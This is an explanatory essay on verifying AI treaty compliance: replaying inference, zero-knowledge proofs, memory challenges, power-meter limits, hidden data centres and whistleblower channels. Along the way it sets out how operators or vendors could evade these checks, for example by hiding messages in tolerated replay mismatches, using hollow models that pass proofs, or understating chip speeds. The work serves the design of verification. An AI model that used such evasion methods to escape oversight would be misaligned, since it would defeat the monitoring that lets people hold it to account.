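Replay means running a declared job again and comparing the result with the record. The two may not match exactly even when the job is the same, because AI chips round their results, which makes the order of addition matter. Suppose a machine keeps three significant figures. It adds 4 to 1,000 and gets 1,000, then adds another 4 and still gets 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

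A GPU splits long sums into parts, and its software chooses the split according to the shape of the data. That shape depends on the batch size, the number of requests the chip is processing together, which changes constantly as customers come and go. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same question over 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the token it rated most likely.

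Most of this variation turns out to be predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs match to the last bit if the operator records:

1. the model of chip;
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the chips used;
3. how the operator divided the AI model among its chips;
4. the versions of all the software;
5. the batch size at each step.

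Only the batch size changes while the system runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step. To reproduce the word choices, the verifier also needs the sampling settings and the random seed, the number that determines the software's "random" choices.

The verifier doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. In one test it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values from part of a small language model. Checking 3,200 typical requests to a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would occupy about three server processors for a day. Imitating the rounding raises that to at least 30, which a verifier could easily afford.

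Replaying work on an imitation of the GPU's normal arithmetic helps against a vendor that has built a secret rule for false answers into its chips, because the imitation won't repeat those answers. But on Nvidia's Hopper chips, short requests sometimes use closed routines that Cankaya hasn't reproduced, and a coalition could blame those routines for a mismatch.

Some routines are also truly unpredictable, because many parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish. Cankaya found this in one routine for compressed models and considers it rare in current inference software. But in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), only 16 of 20 repeated GPU runs matched the original token for token, and the routine responsible remains unidentified.

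Exact replay is less developed for training than for inference, yet a training limit depends on it. Cankaya tested only inference, and training software makes more use of addition whose results can vary between runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek already uses repeatable alternatives, but a verifier would have to require them before the run starts.

### What replay detects

Karvonen and colleagues developed a method for when exact replay isn't possible. The operator and verifier use the same random seed, so they should nearly always choose the same token. Where they differ, the verifier calculates how far the operator's token fell behind its own choice. It averages these gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs normally produce.

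The test used three models of 8 to 30 billion parameters and about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. Over 98 per cent of tokens matched between honest machines. The dishonest set-ups included a heavily compressed model, a wrong seed and a slightly higher temperature (the setting that controls how random the wording is).

Karvonen and colleagues measured detection with a score that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation, calculated at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. After 300 tokens, the method scored above 0.999 at detecting a model compressed to 4-bit numbers. Detecting compression of the model's working memory to 8 bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

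For the largest model, the method could reliably detect the change in temperature when the verifier used the same set-up as the operator, but not when the honest runs came from a mixture of A100 and H200 chips. A coalition could exploit this by insisting that the verifier accept many kinds of hardware as honest. The verifier should therefore produce the honest runs itself, because whoever supplies them decides how much deviation the test allows.

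A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent is also high for a treaty, because a verifier that tested 10,000 groups of tokens a day would wrongly flag about 100 of them. Exact replay gives a pass or fail, so it leaves fewer ambiguous results to investigate.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a stricter version that counts every token that differs from the replay. The verifier can check the whole conversation in one pass, without regenerating the answer token by token. But the operator could hide part of a message in any mismatch the verifier tolerates.

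Some schemes compare fingerprints of a model's internal values instead of its output text. Karvonen and colleagues could detect the 4-bit model this way from two tokens. However, an operator could write any text, run the permitted model over it and submit valid fingerprints, because the fingerprints only show that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it.

### What replay reveals about other work

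Replay is mainly evidence of accuracy, but rounding can reveal a little about completeness. If an operator declares a batch of four requests and secretly adds a fifth, the different batch size may change the rounding in the declared answers. A replay with four requests would then not match those answers.

A mismatch on replay is an unreliable sign of hidden requests, because changing the batch size doesn't always change the answer. Cankaya found that some neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, occasionally gave identical results, and that batch size had no effect when the chip was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never affected the answer, so a mismatch could reveal an extra request but not what it was for. Hidden work in a separate batch would leave no trace in the answer.

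Software that rounds the same way whatever the batch size makes replay easier, but it also removes the clue that rounding gives about batch size. *BlockLock* (2026) describes a system that keeps the shape of the batch fixed, so an answer stays the same whichever requests share the chip. An operator could fill the rest of the batch with undeclared requests, and the declared answers would still replay perfectly. Cankaya suggests that rules could require software whose rounding depends on the property the verifier wants to check.

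The choice also affects how fast the operator can run its workloads. Cankaya puts the loss of speed from one well-known set of batch-independent routines at about 20 per cent, while *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) gives 61.5 per cent for a basic version of the same work. DeepSeek claims that its routines lose very little speed. Another approach fixes the same order of addition on every type of chip. This gave identical results for one common kind of layer on three generations of Nvidia GPUs in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

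### What a zero-knowledge proof proves

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a specified calculation on hidden data gave a stated result. For example, an operator can commit to a model's weights and later prove that those weights produced a given answer to a given question. The verifier checks the proof without seeing the weights.

A sound proof is strong evidence that a calculation was done correctly, even if the parties collude, but it covers only the calculation in its specification. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a proof certifies an AI task when the specification ties together the model, the input and the computation. If the specification leaves out the model's identity, the operator could run the wrong model and still produce a valid proof.

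A proof may also be valid even though the operator did less work than it declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites research showing that a "hollow" model can pass proofs of inference while using little compute. An operator could then declare compute-heavy work, run something that needs much less compute and use the remaining chip time in secret.

Making a proof takes much more computation than checking one. *Seal, Then Sample* tests a less demanding method on models with up to 70 billion parameters. The operator seals a record of the whole calculation in chunks, then proves only a sample of them. In one run, the operator sealed 163 chunks and proved five. Preparing and proving a single inference took 13.9 hours, while checking it took 46 seconds.

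Sampling makes each proof weaker, because if an operator falsifies one of the 163 chunks, a random sample of five includes it only about 3 per cent of the time. A hundred machines working at that speed could cover about 173 inferences a day. If each false inference contained only one false chunk, a day without a failed proof would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that no more than about 56 per cent of inferences were false.

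Training is even harder to prove, because it repeats a calculation many times. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years. *zkLLMPoT* instead certifies the outcome of training, which takes less time for a much larger model than earlier systems need to prove one step. Its benchmarks used artificial inputs. To help enforce a training limit, such a certificate would also have to show how many steps the operator ran.

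### A day of proofs on 100 GPUs

The verifier can check a sample of requests, so proofs may be useful long before they are practical for every request. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through LLaMA-2-13B, a language model with 13 billion parameters.

One GPU can make about 108 such proofs a day, and 100 GPUs can make about 10,760. If the verifier picks the requests at random and every proof succeeds, it can be 95 per cent confident that the false share is at most about 3/10,760, or 0.028 per cent. Those 100 GPUs would be 0.05 per cent of a fleet of 200,000.

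This result depends on what one proof covers. A single pass can cover a whole request if the operator feeds in the question and the finished answer together. But Karvonen and colleagues also cite an estimate of 18 days for a 2,000-token answer, which assumes a separate proof for each token. Committing to the weights takes another 986 seconds, which matters little unless the operator has to repeat it every time.

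| What each proof requires | Requests proved per day on 100 GPUs | False share a clean day rules out |
|---|---|---|
| One pass per request, weights committed in advance | About 10,760 | Above 0.028% |
| One pass per request, weights committed each time | About 4,830 | Above 0.062% |
| A separate pass for each of 2,000 tokens | About 5 | Above 45% |

The first row seems reasonable for a verifier that checks finished answers, but it is based on a small model. If each proof took ten times as long for a larger model, the limit would rise to 0.28 per cent. Memory may be a more immediate obstacle than time. Measurements in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* show that provers run out of memory before data transfer speed constrains them.

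Even the best figure, 0.028 per cent, leaves room for about 4.7 million violations a day if the fleet handles 17 billion requests. A day on which checks find no violations makes a higher number unlikely, but it can't show that every request followed the rules.

The estimate also holds only for recorded requests. The verifier can't pick a job that the operator never recorded, so no number of successful proofs would reveal anything about it.

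### Filling the memory with known data

A memory challenge tests completeness more directly, because a hidden AI model has to be stored somewhere. The verifier fills a chip's memory with random data and later asks questions about it:

1. The verifier sends the chip enough random data to fill most of its memory, and keeps a copy.
2. At an unpredictable time, it names some parts of the data and sends a fresh random number.
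3. The chip hashes those parts together with the new number and returns the result.
4. The verifier checks both the answer and how long it took.

The data has to be random so that the operator can't compress it or regenerate it from a short formula. Suppose a GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory and the verifier fills 70 of them with random data. If the operator needs 40 gigabytes for a hidden model, it has to delete 30 gigabytes of that data. If the verifier then asks about ten randomly chosen parts, the chance that none of them was deleted is about 0.4 per cent.

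The operator could move the data to another machine instead of deleting it, then fetch it when asked. The time limit is meant to prevent this. A modern GPU can read 30 gigabytes from its own memory in about 15 milliseconds, while a 400-gigabit network link takes at least 600 milliseconds to deliver that much. GPUs in the same server often have much faster links, which could cut the delay to under 100 milliseconds. If the questions cover only a little data, the difference may be a few millionths of a second, too small to measure over the internet.

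The verifier therefore has to disconnect the machine during the test, measure the time from nearby, or test all the connected machines at once. Each option needs someone or something on site that the coalition doesn't control. The chips also can't serve customers while their memory is full of random data.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this method for cases where nobody can trust the GPU or the computer that controls it. The timings showed whether data was in the GPU's own memory or the host computer's, and loading a large model pushed the test data out of the GPU's memory.

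Monfared and colleagues also tried timed puzzles, such as multiplying two large random matrices. A chip that is busy with something else should answer late. They describe their measurements as indicators of use and don't claim they are proof. One difficulty is that the puzzles run on the operator's own hardware, which the operator and vendor may have modified.

A vendor could defeat the memory test by selling a chip with 96 gigabytes of memory as one with 80. The verifier would fill all the memory it knew about, leaving 16 gigabytes for hidden work. Similarly, a chip faster than the vendor admits could finish the verifier's puzzles on time while also doing other work.

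### What a power meter can rule out

Every operation on a chip uses energy, so a power meter might show whether a chip did more than its operator declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* describes the power that a chip draws as:

P = rF + P₀

A chip's power draw can be written as P = rF + P₀, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the power for everything else, such as cooling and idle circuits. The verifier sees only P. A low reading could mean that the chip did few operations or that each one used little energy, and the operator controls much of what determines the energy per operation. On an Nvidia A100, the operations that used the most energy used about 25 times as much as those that used the least. Most of the difference came from the number format, since shorter numbers need less energy.

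Even with an honest meter and a true declaration, which the analysis assumes, an operator can hide work by doing the declared work as cheaply as possible and spending the saved energy on something else. If r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy costs of a declared operation, C is the number of declared operations, ΔE₀ is the uncertainty in the other energy use and r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden operation, the limit is:

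hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × C + ΔE₀] / r_hidden

Suppose an A100 spends 42 per cent of its capacity on declared work in a 16-bit format, or about 131 trillion operations per second. Each operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so the operator could save up to 143 watts by making each one use the least energy instead of the most. Uncertainty about the rest of the power draw adds 41 watts, for a total of up to 184 watts. Hidden operations on 8-bit numbers can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each, so 184 watts could power about 360 trillion of them per second.

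The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The A100 can perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 58 per cent of that is again about 360 trillion. In the worst case, therefore, the meter can't rule out hidden 8-bit work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full 16-bit capacity.

Real schedules may never reach this limit, because it assumes that the operator gets the best possible value for every cost at once. The researchers also built a working attack, in which a dishonest run used the same total energy as an honest one while hiding work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The worst case for this chip therefore probably lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

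Extra knowledge lowers the limit. Each row of this table adds to the one above:

| What the verifier knows | Hidden work it can't rule out, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The meter reading and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from a replay | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work resembles one of two real AI workloads | 0.071 |
| That the chip was never cold or idle during the test | 0.059 |

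The drop to 0.34 also requires the verifier to know the chip's clock speed, which affects the energy used per operation. No method for checking clock speed against a dishonest operator is ready to use. Unless the verifier knows it, the limit stays at about 1, so replay adds very little. An antenna beside the rack might measure the clock, but the researchers left that for later work.

The figures come only from A100s. The researchers measured energy with the chip's own counter, so a verifier facing a dishonest vendor would have to repeat the measurements with an independent meter. The analysis also gives no limit for a whole cluster. If the 0.059 figure applied to 10,000 A100s, the hidden work could still reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict training limit MIRI proposed, in about two months.

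The meter is almost useless if the declaration is false, because an operator that never did the declared work can use all of its time and energy for something else. With the same figures, claiming that declared work used about 40 per cent of the chip's capacity would be enough to hide 8-bit work running all the time.

### When the vendor understates a chip's speed

The power analysis takes each chip's maximum speed from the vendor's published specifications. Even when the vendor is honest, this speed is usually higher than the chip reaches in practice, which makes the verifier more cautious than necessary. The limit falls from 1.16 to 0.91 when it is calculated from speeds the researchers measured.

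A colluding vendor would instead publish a figure that is too low. The operator could then declare honest work that appears to occupy the chip all day, finish it early and use the remaining time for hidden work.

The meter probably wouldn't reveal this. For an A100 that seems fully occupied, the uncertainty about energy alone would allow hidden work equal to 2.39 times the chip's capacity. The limit on hidden work is zero only because the chip seems to have no free time, and that depends on the false figure.

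Adding up chip time from proofs or replays fails for the same reason, so the verifier has to time some of the operator's chips itself. A chip with a hidden slow mode could still pass.

### Which kinds of evidence to combine

Replay and power readings complement each other. The power analysis assumes that the declaration is true, and replay can test that assumption on a random sample. Replay can't detect separate hidden work, but power readings put some limit on it. Baker and colleagues combine the two in their analogue-sensor layer, but they list predicting a job's best possible speed and its power use as an unsolved problem.

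Power readings combined with a proof are weaker evidence than power readings combined with replay. A proof can confirm the answer without measuring how much energy the declared work needed, so the limit stays at 1.16 even if the proof also confirms the number format. To tighten that limit, the verifier has to rerun the work on suitable hardware.

Memory challenges work well with the secure gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed. A hidden training run has to store its partly trained model between steps. If the verifier overwrites the memory and disks of all the connected machines at once, the operator loses that model and has to restart the run, unless it has already sent a copy out. The gateway is meant to make sending a copy far too slow.

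The verifier would have to do this at least once a day, because a cluster of 10,000 GPUs can reach MIRI's training limit in about 28 hours. Each time, the operator would have to stop serving customers and reload its permitted models. This may be acceptable for a few suspicious clusters, but probably not for a whole industry.

Other combinations add less than they seem to:

| Combination | Why both can fail |
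|---|---|
| Replay and zero-knowledge proofs | The operator never recorded the hidden job |
| Power readings and timed puzzles | The vendor understated the chip's speed |
| Memory challenges and timed puzzles | Another machine answers, or the chip has hidden capacity |
| Replay on the vendor's GPUs and fingerprints from the same GPUs | A secret rule produces the same false values in both |

The vendor is the common cause in most of these failures, and a verifier can reduce the vendor's influence by replaying samples on ordinary processors from another company. The auditor can also be a common cause, because if one auditor reads the meter, times the memory test and chooses the records for replay, bribing that auditor defeats all three checks.

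## Hidden data centres and the people who know of them

Replay, proofs and power readings can only check data centres that the verifier knows about. If a verifier would catch any forbidden job at the declared sites, an operator could train its forbidden model in a building it never declared. The declared sites would still pass every test, so their clean results are no evidence either way about other buildings. Better checks at declared sites may even push cheating into hidden ones, since a rational cheater picks the route least likely to be discovered.

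A company acting alone would find it hard to hide a large site. It has to buy chips, get building permits and connect to the grid, and each step leaves a record with someone who has little reason to lie. A government can prevent or suppress most of those records. It can order a domestic vendor to deliver chips without recording the sale, supply electricity from its own plant, declare the site a military base and jail anyone who talks about it.

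Cankaya treats hidden data centres as out of scope for his system of gateways and audit rooms, although he calls them "a very important, upstream problem". He thinks the solutions are "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped".

### What an outsider can find

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into keeping known chips within the rules, bringing new chips under control and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require less computing.

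Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's estimated 20.2 million frontier chips to an owner, but it has identified the buildings that house only about 3 million, or 15 per cent of the total. A verifier may therefore know which company owns a set of chips without knowing where they are. An inspectorate with legal powers could probably locate many more, because Epoch AI was looking for large sites that it could confirm from permits, company documents and satellite images.

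Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and may fit into a building of 2,000 square metres with an array of cooling towers outside. That looks odd, because only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites look more ordinary:

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations | Time to perform 10²⁶ operations |
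|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |

The times assume 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip at full use. To exceed a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations within a few months, an operator needs a site of about the size that satellites can recognise. If the limit is 10²⁴, a shipping container is enough. A lower training limit is therefore much harder to enforce against hidden sites.

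The estimate that satellite detection may fail below 10 MW comes from a single image classifier. It recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find data centres below 10 MW.

Electricity records can help reveal a hidden data centre, because data centres draw nearly constant power day and night while most commercial buildings don't. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and the US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The verifier also needs the power company to hand over its records, and a state-owned company could leave out the hidden data centre.

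### Concealment on purpose

An operator trying to hide can do better than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten think a verifier couldn't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. They suggest a rough upper bound of a million chips, the number that might still have no known owner after further tracing. A tenth of those could perform 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. The bound leaves out chips with a known owner, but an owner in a coalition could move some of its chips into a hidden hall.

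A state that builds reactors for aircraft carriers could probably power a large hidden cluster off the grid, without involving a power company. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, and the reactors on some carriers can supply up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity.

A data centre might be hard to detect under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, considered a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s in 75 to 100 steel pods on the seabed. Its heat would usually disperse before it warmed the surface enough for a satellite to detect. An underwater microphone would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the sound, which usually means inside the state's territorial waters. Even then, the transformers' hum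 would sound much like a wind farm's or a pumping station's.

Maintenance is the main obstacle to hiding a data centre underwater. When Meta trained a version of its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Many network faults require someone to unplug a part or clean a fibre. An underwater operator would need either a lot of spare equipment or frequent visits by ship, which satellites could see.

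Building the site would also attract attention, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables for such a cluster. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheating state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff look normal. These sites may be easier to detect once they are running. For example, seismic sensors can pick up vibrations from an underground cooling plant, but they have to be nearby, and the operator can dampen the vibrations.

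Surveillance that works best while a data centre is being built has to start early. If a state finishes a hidden site before the agreement takes effect, inspectors have to rely on archived satellite images and on people who remember the construction.

### Smaller targets every year

The sites a verifier has to find are also getting smaller. Better algorithms have historically reduced the computing needed for a given AI capability by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a forbidden model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. An operator that needs a site with cooling towers when an agreement begins could therefore need only a shipping container before it ends.

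Chips are also becoming more energy efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that efficiency improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, in five years a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s would draw about 12 MW, close to the size at which satellite detection may begin to fail.

An operator may also be able to spread a training run over several small sites, none of which looks suspicious. Baker and colleagues argue that this would weaken methods that rely on satellite images more than methods that rely on people, because many small sites need many accomplices.

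### Who would know about a hidden site

Baker and colleagues list the people who might know about a large undeclared cluster: the officials who ordered it, the engineers who train the model, the builders, guards and maintenance crews, and the finance and legal staff. Employees of companies that supply chips, power or other equipment might also know, as might anyone who alters records elsewhere to hide that chips are missing.

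Published papers list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These counts probably leave out most of the people who built and ran the data centres. A secret project could manage with fewer people, since it has no product to launch. Baker and colleagues also expect the number to fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering, though people would still have to build and repair the site.

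Many people who know of a hidden data centre wouldn't realise that they had seen a violation. An electrician may know that a company has four halls without knowing that it declared three. Most employees of Crypto AG likewise never learned who owned it. Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to be able to compare the operator's declarations with what they know from their own work.

### The chance that somebody talks

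If each of n insiders has an independent chance q of disclosing the secret in a given year, the chance of at least one disclosure is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If each insider has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63 per cent with 1,000 insiders and 5 per cent with 50.

Besides telling fewer people, a state can choose people who are unlikely to talk. If vetting cuts each person's yearly chance of leaking to 0.01 per cent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 insiders leaks in a year falls to about 10 per cent.

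Fear and loyalty have a different effect because they influence everyone at once. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the project's security is good enough to keep everybody silent for as long as it lasts. In the other 20 per cent of cases, each insider has a 0.5 per cent chance of talking each year. The average chance per person is still 0.1 per cent, but the results for a large project are very different:

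| Assumption | 1,000 insiders, one year | 1,000 insiders, five years | 50 insiders, one year | 50 insiders, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, 0.1% each | 63% | 99% | 5% | 22% |
| Independent, 0.01% each after vetting | 10% | 39% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 80% chance that all stay silent, otherwise 0.5% each | 20% | 20% | 4% | 14% |

In the last row, the chance of a leak from 1,000 people levels off at 20 per cent, however long the verifier waits. Adding insiders doesn't raise that limit either, just as extra audits add little when one party controls them all.

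### How frauds and secret programmes came to light

The rate of 0.1 per cent is only an assumption, so it helps to look at how real secrets, such as fraud, are discovered. The 2026 report of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body, covers 2,402 cases in which its members investigated fraud against an organisation. Tips were almost three times as likely to uncover a fraud as internal audits, the next most common method, according to CFO Brew's *Employees are your best defense in the fight against fraud*. Accounting Today's *Organizations lose 5% to fraud each year* reports that 43 per cent of frauds were detected after a tip.

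Employees supplied just over half of the fraud tips. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024*, an earlier edition, another 21 per cent came from customers and 11 per cent from vendors. A verifier should therefore open its reporting channel to the firms that sell chillers and transformers as well as to AI engineers.

These figures probably overstate how well whistleblowing would find hidden data centres. They cover only frauds that somebody discovered. In most of them the employer was the victim and wanted to know, whereas the employer at a hidden data centre is breaking the rule. Accounting Today also reports that a typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection, and a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in four months.

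Government secrets are a closer comparison. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimated leak rates from three US cases that insiders eventually exposed. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the National Security Agency (NSA). The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests in criminal cases.

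| Case | Most people who could have known | Years until exposure | Minimum chance of a leak per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

All three rates are well below 0.1 per cent. With 1,000 insiders, they give a 0.4 to 22 per cent chance of a leak each year, rather than 63 per cent.

Grimes deliberately used high headcounts, which make the rates low. The 30,000 people in the PRISM case are the NSA's entire staff, and most of them probably knew nothing about it. If only 1,000 knew, the same method gives a rate of 0.012 per cent, about 30 times as high. The sample contains only secrets that came out, which biases the rates upward. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* explains that Grimes's model treats leaks as independent events. That assumption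 is least realistic when one security service watches everybody. All three cases come from a country with a free press, so the rates may be too high for a state that can silence its newspapers.

The FBI case shows why it matters who receives the reports. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the faulty tests, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Someone reporting a hidden data centre would be ignored too if the only hotline went to the government that built it.

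### Protecting whistleblowers from their own state

Baker and colleagues doubt that ordinary secure communication is enough for this. Encryption and anonymous browsing don't protect an employee who works under a camera or whose computer contains a backdoor. They propose face-to-face meetings instead:

1. The verifier secures a building near the operator's offices.
2. The agreement requires the operator to send relevant employees there at regular intervals, whether or not they have anything to report.
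3. Every visit lasts the same time, so the length of a meeting doesn't give a whistleblower away.
4. In a supervised room, the employee reads the parts of the operator's declaration that concern their own work. Representatives of both sides are present, but neither can see the screen.
5. The employee can tell the verifier in private if something is wrong.

The meetings would cost little compared with most technical checks. If 1,000 employees each attended two half-hour meetings a year, the meetings would take 1,000 hours, about half a working year for one interviewer.

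The operator might leave the employees who know most off its list. The verifier can check for this by comparing the list with scientific publications and social media, checking whether the number of staff is plausible, and testing whether the people who come know what their jobs require. Any impostor the operator sends could also reveal the deception. For very large suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees, Baker and colleagues suggest inviting mainly the most relevant employees.

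These visits are less useful for a site that doesn't officially exist, because the state can keep the site's staff off every list. The verifier could still ask other employees about colleagues who left suddenly or stopped publishing. It could also keep in touch with specialists whose help a cheater would need. One academic interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

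Whistleblowers also need a reason to take the risk. Baker and colleagues suggest financial rewards, asylum and training that presents reporting as legitimate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their tips help collect, and it reported about $600 million in awards in 2023. A state that breaks a treaty may never pay a fine, so other governments would have to fund the reward. Asylum helps only people who can leave, and someone whose parents or children can't leave may still stay silent. Baker and colleagues accept that these measures may not overcome a determined effort to choose loyal staff and keep them apart.

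### Interviews and the risk of abuse

Interviews can reveal a violation even when employees want to hide it. Two technicians who invent a reason for a missing delivery may disagree about the date or the driver's name unless they have rehearsed their story.

Interviews also give the verifier a chance to spy. An interviewer could ask about an unreleased model or try to recruit an engineer as an agent. Baker and colleagues would limit the conversation to agreed questions, and the operator could ask its employees afterwards whether the interviewer had kept to them.

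That safeguard conflicts with the employee's protection. If a security officer can ask what the verifier wanted to know, the officer can also ask what the employee answered. The operator would need a way to report an improper question without questioning each visitor, perhaps through an observer from a country that both sides accept.

Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them. A government could use the same machines on dissidents, or on its own staff to find out who had talked to the verifier.

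### False reports and secret evidence

A large reward for reporting hidden data centres will also attract false reports. Baker and colleagues would pay only for allegations that someone can confirm independently. This removes the profit from a false report, but it doesn't stop a coalition from filing false reports to waste the inspectors' time.

Suppose a verifier receives 100 tips, two of which are true, and can inspect 20 sites. If it chooses at random, it has a 36 per cent chance of visiting at least one hidden data centre. If the coalition adds 100 false tips, the chance falls to 19 per cent. The verifier should therefore use satellite images, power records and chip sales to decide which tips to follow up first.

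A rival state could also invent a tip to get into a military base. The host would then have a legitimate reason to refuse, but a host that was hiding a cluster there could give the same reason. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspection does. That rule would need limits on how often each side can demand access, or an honest state would have to choose between exposing its military secrets and looking guilty.

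National intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers without the host state's permission. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors have often learned of violations from these agencies. An international inspectorate would struggle to use these methods itself, because few states would agree to let it spy on them.

Intelligence is hard to use in public. An agency that reveals its evidence may expose how it intercepts messages or get an informant killed. If it reveals nothing, other countries have to take its word. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has an interest in catching the other. That interest should make both look hard, but it gives the third country less reason to trust their reports. Either might exaggerate weak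 evidence to justify leaving the agreement, or keep quiet about strong evidence to gain a concession elsewhere.

An agency can reduce this problem by telling international inspectors where to look without revealing its source. Other countries can then judge the inspectors' findings. This works best for large sites. With a day's warning, an operator could drive 100 chips away in a van, but would struggle to remove 10,000 chips along with their racks, cables and cooling towers.
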